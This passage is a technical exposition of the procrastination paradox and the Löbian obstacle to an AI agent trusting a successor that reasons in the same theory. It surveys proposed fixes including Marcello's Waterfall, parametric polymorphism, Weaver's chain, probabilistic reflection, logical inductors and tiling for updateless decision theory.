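Fallenstein and Soares's procrastination paradox shows what could go wrong if a theory did let each agent trust an equal successor. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons: "If I wait, at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it will be pressed later. In both cases it gets pressed, so I may wait." The agent waits, and since every later step is the same, it waits forever.

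An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button because it cannot prove that a later version's proofs are right, and so cannot justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares describe Löb's obstacle as what solves the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and they warn that fixing either problem may bring back the other.

Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of theories, known as Marcello's Waterfall, meant to let agents delegate indefinitely. According to the forum post *Vingean Reflection*, the Waterfall suffers from procrastination directly because of the trust it provides. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains why. If T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on all extend PA, and each proves the soundness of the next, then they all have only non-standard models.

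The button story can be turned into a proof, provided that a single program lists the axioms of all the theories. Let □_i mean provability in T_i, and let agent i press the button unless T_i proves that some later agent will. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula P(i), "agent i presses", for which PA proves

P(i) ↔ ¬□_i(some agent after i presses).

Now reason in T_i about the next agent:

1. If agent i + 1 presses, then some agent after i presses.
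2. If agent i + 1 does not press, then T_(i+1) proves that some agent after i + 1 presses.
3. T_(i+1) is sound, so in that case some agent after i + 1 does press.
4. Either way, some agent after i presses.

Each T_i proves line 4, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button, which makes line 4 false of the ordinary numbers. T_i also proves, for each particular j, that agent j does not press, because the proof agent j relies on can be checked in T_i. So in any model of T_i, the agent who presses the button must have a non-standard number.

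So an endless chain of full trust requires theories that prove false statements about which step of a plan will ever happen. The theorem does not rule out endless chains that rely on less than full soundness.

### A theory with a parameter

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every agent keep the same theory but makes its trust slightly weaker at each use. When Muehlhauser asked about promising approaches to the obstacle, Weaver named this one as his preference. A simple version adds to T a name κ for an unspecified number, together with the following axiom for each formula A:

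if κ > 0 and □_κ A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

Here □_κ means provability in T_κ, the enlarged theory itself, and A may also mention an arbitrary action or time. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the provable sentence is about κ and the conclusion is about κ − 1.

If T is sound, then T_κ is sound whichever ordinary natural number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose they hold when κ is k − 1. Then if T_κ proves A(κ), A(k − 1) is true, which is what the axiom requires when κ is k. By induction, the axioms hold for every k, so anything T_κ proves about κ is true of every ordinary natural number.

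Suppose an agent acts at time t only if T_κ proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from t. The agent considers building a successor that will take over at time t + 1 with the same theory and rule.

1. If κ = 0, the requirement covers no steps and holds trivially.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will act only on a proof in T_κ that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from t + 1.
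3. By the new axiom, the successor's action keeps the world safe for κ − 1 steps from t + 1.
4. Building the successor is itself a safe step, so the world is safe for κ steps from t.

The builder may go ahead, and its successor can use the same argument about the next agent. Since κ could be any number, the world stays safe for any number of steps. *Vingean Reflection* lists parametric polymorphism among the approaches that avoid procrastination. An agent that has to get the button pressed within κ steps cannot leave the job to a successor, because κ might be 0. If the goal is only that someone presses the button eventually, the agent still cannot justify waiting, because the new axiom does not help it when κ = 0.

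The drawback is that the agent does not fully trust reports about matters unrelated to κ. In the spaceship case, the agent can infer "κ = 0 or A" from a report that T_κ proves A, but it cannot infer A. This resembles Weaver's result that JA is equivalent to "A or a contradiction is assertible", though the agent here has no rule that lets it ignore the possibility that κ = 0.

### Endless trust in safety claims

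A second construction by Fallenstein limits which sentences agents trust each other about. Fallenstein and Soares report that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right whenever it proves a claim of the form "every number passes this finite check". In a computable world, "the AI never destroys the world" is such a claim, because one can check it up to any given time. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not, so the proof of the procrastination theorem fails at its first step. Each theory proves the next one consistent, which makes the next one weaker in that sense, but the sequence never ends, so the agents never run out of rewrites.

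Many goals are not purely about safety. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that seek a high total reward over time, with later rewards discounted to keep the total finite. An agent can then check stage by stage that a plan earns at least as much as the fallback. At every time, what the plan has earned so far plus the most it could still earn must be at least what the fallback has earned by that or any other time.

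Discounting also gives the agent a reason not to delay pressing the button, since a later press is worth less and never pressing is worth nothing. A commenter in the forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that optimality is probably provable for utilities of this kind, but is unsure whether we should want them. The commenter asks whether a wonderful civilisation that lasts for a finite time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. With discounting it could, if it lasts long enough.

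### Weaver's chain

Weaver's finite chain ends because each successor accepts fewer J's. To continue it indefinitely, he adds constants κ_1, κ_2, κ_3 and so on, with the axioms κ_1 = κ_2 + 1, κ_2 = κ_3 + 1 and so on. Agent i acts only if it can prove that its action leads to G with κ_i J's in front. The first agent can then approve the second:

1. If I build agent 2, it will take some action for which it has a proof that the action leads to G with κ_2 J's.
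2. Whatever is provable is assertible, so it is assertible that the action leads to G with κ_2 J's.
3. It is also assertible that agent 2 takes the action, by capture. So G with κ_2 + 1 J's holds.
4. That is G with κ_1 J's, which is what my licence requires.

All the agents reason in the same theory, and none is weaker than the one before, even though their licences look stricter and stricter. The constants have no definite values, so replacing each constant with the next turns one agent's situation into its successor's.

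No ordinary numbers can satisfy all the axioms for the constants, since counting down from κ_1 would have to continue forever. Any finite set of these axioms does hold for some ordinary numbers, so adding all of them to a consistent base theory keeps it consistent. Weaver assumes without proof that his results about assertibility carry over to the theory with these constants. The assumption matters because his original guarantee, that the agent never acts on a false arithmetical sentence, required a theory whose axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. He suggests thinking of κ_1 as an unspecified, very large number and admits that the system is non-standard.

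The chain also allows procrastination. Building the next agent counts as an action, so each agent can meet its licence by building another, and none ever has to do anything else towards G. Weaver told Muehlhauser that the procrastination theorem makes precise his impression that only non-standard solutions are possible, and that the problem description may be missing something essential. His chain also gives up the box rule, because an agent is not allowed to treat the assertibility of its licensing sentence as a licence. He mentions that infinite degrees of assertibility could restore the rule, but does not work this out.

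### Trust as a link between logic and the world

Perhaps the builder should not try to prove soundness at all. A forum post argues that soundness concerns the link between a logic and what its sentences describe, and that this link lies outside the logic. An agent that relies on this link for its own proofs has the same reason to rely on it for another source's proof in the same logic, so it can delegate without proving anything about soundness.

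A commenter objected that this does not yet describe a different agent. If the belief affects what the agent does, we can describe the agent as reasoning in a larger logic L′, which is the original logic L plus the belief that L is sound. Such an agent can trust others that reason in L, but not those that reason in L′ as it does. If the belief does not affect what the agent does, the agent is the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and has the same problem.

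The post's author answered that the successor doesn't need to believe that L is sound. It only has to produce valid proofs in L, and the builder can trust those proofs because it trusts L, whatever else the successor believes. This answer is good for an assistant, or for a successor that acts only on proofs in L and never delegates. But a successor that approves a third agent in the way the builder approved it must act on the belief that L is sound. As the commenter argued, the builder then has to trust decisions that proofs in L alone do not justify.

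L cannot define truth for its own sentences, by Tarski's theorem, but a stronger logic can. The author considers this move disingenuous, since an agent that tried to justify the stronger logic would need a still stronger one. This regress is the same sequence of theories that the successor problem began with. Calling trust a belief about the world explains why a designer may reasonably build it in, but the designer still has to decide how many generations it covers.

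### Probability instead of proof

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold when an agent reasons with probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that there is a consistent way to assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, so that if the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. The agent knows its own probabilities to any degree of precision, though not exactly. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system procrastinates in almost the same way as the systems based on proof. Probabilistic trust in a successor is enough for the button argument to apply.

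Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later constructed an algorithm, the logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. It has a form of self-trust. Roughly, assuming it will later give A a probability above p, its present probability for A is at least about p. An agent of this kind can defer to conclusions it has not reached yet, which an agent limited to proofs in T cannot do in general. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so it does not establish how reliable the deference is at any particular step. It also concerns beliefs, whereas a builder has to approve actions.

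Demski and colleagues study actions directly. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no incentive to change it over time, and they look for tiling results for updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version of the theory chooses a policy that gives a response to every possible observation. If a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to, any policy that involves self-modification is no better than one that leads to the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

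They find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything, leaving no later decision to trust. In the other version, the agent decides on each response separately while uncertain about the rest, which is closer to the situation of a builder that cannot predict its successor. Their first theorem for this version assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.
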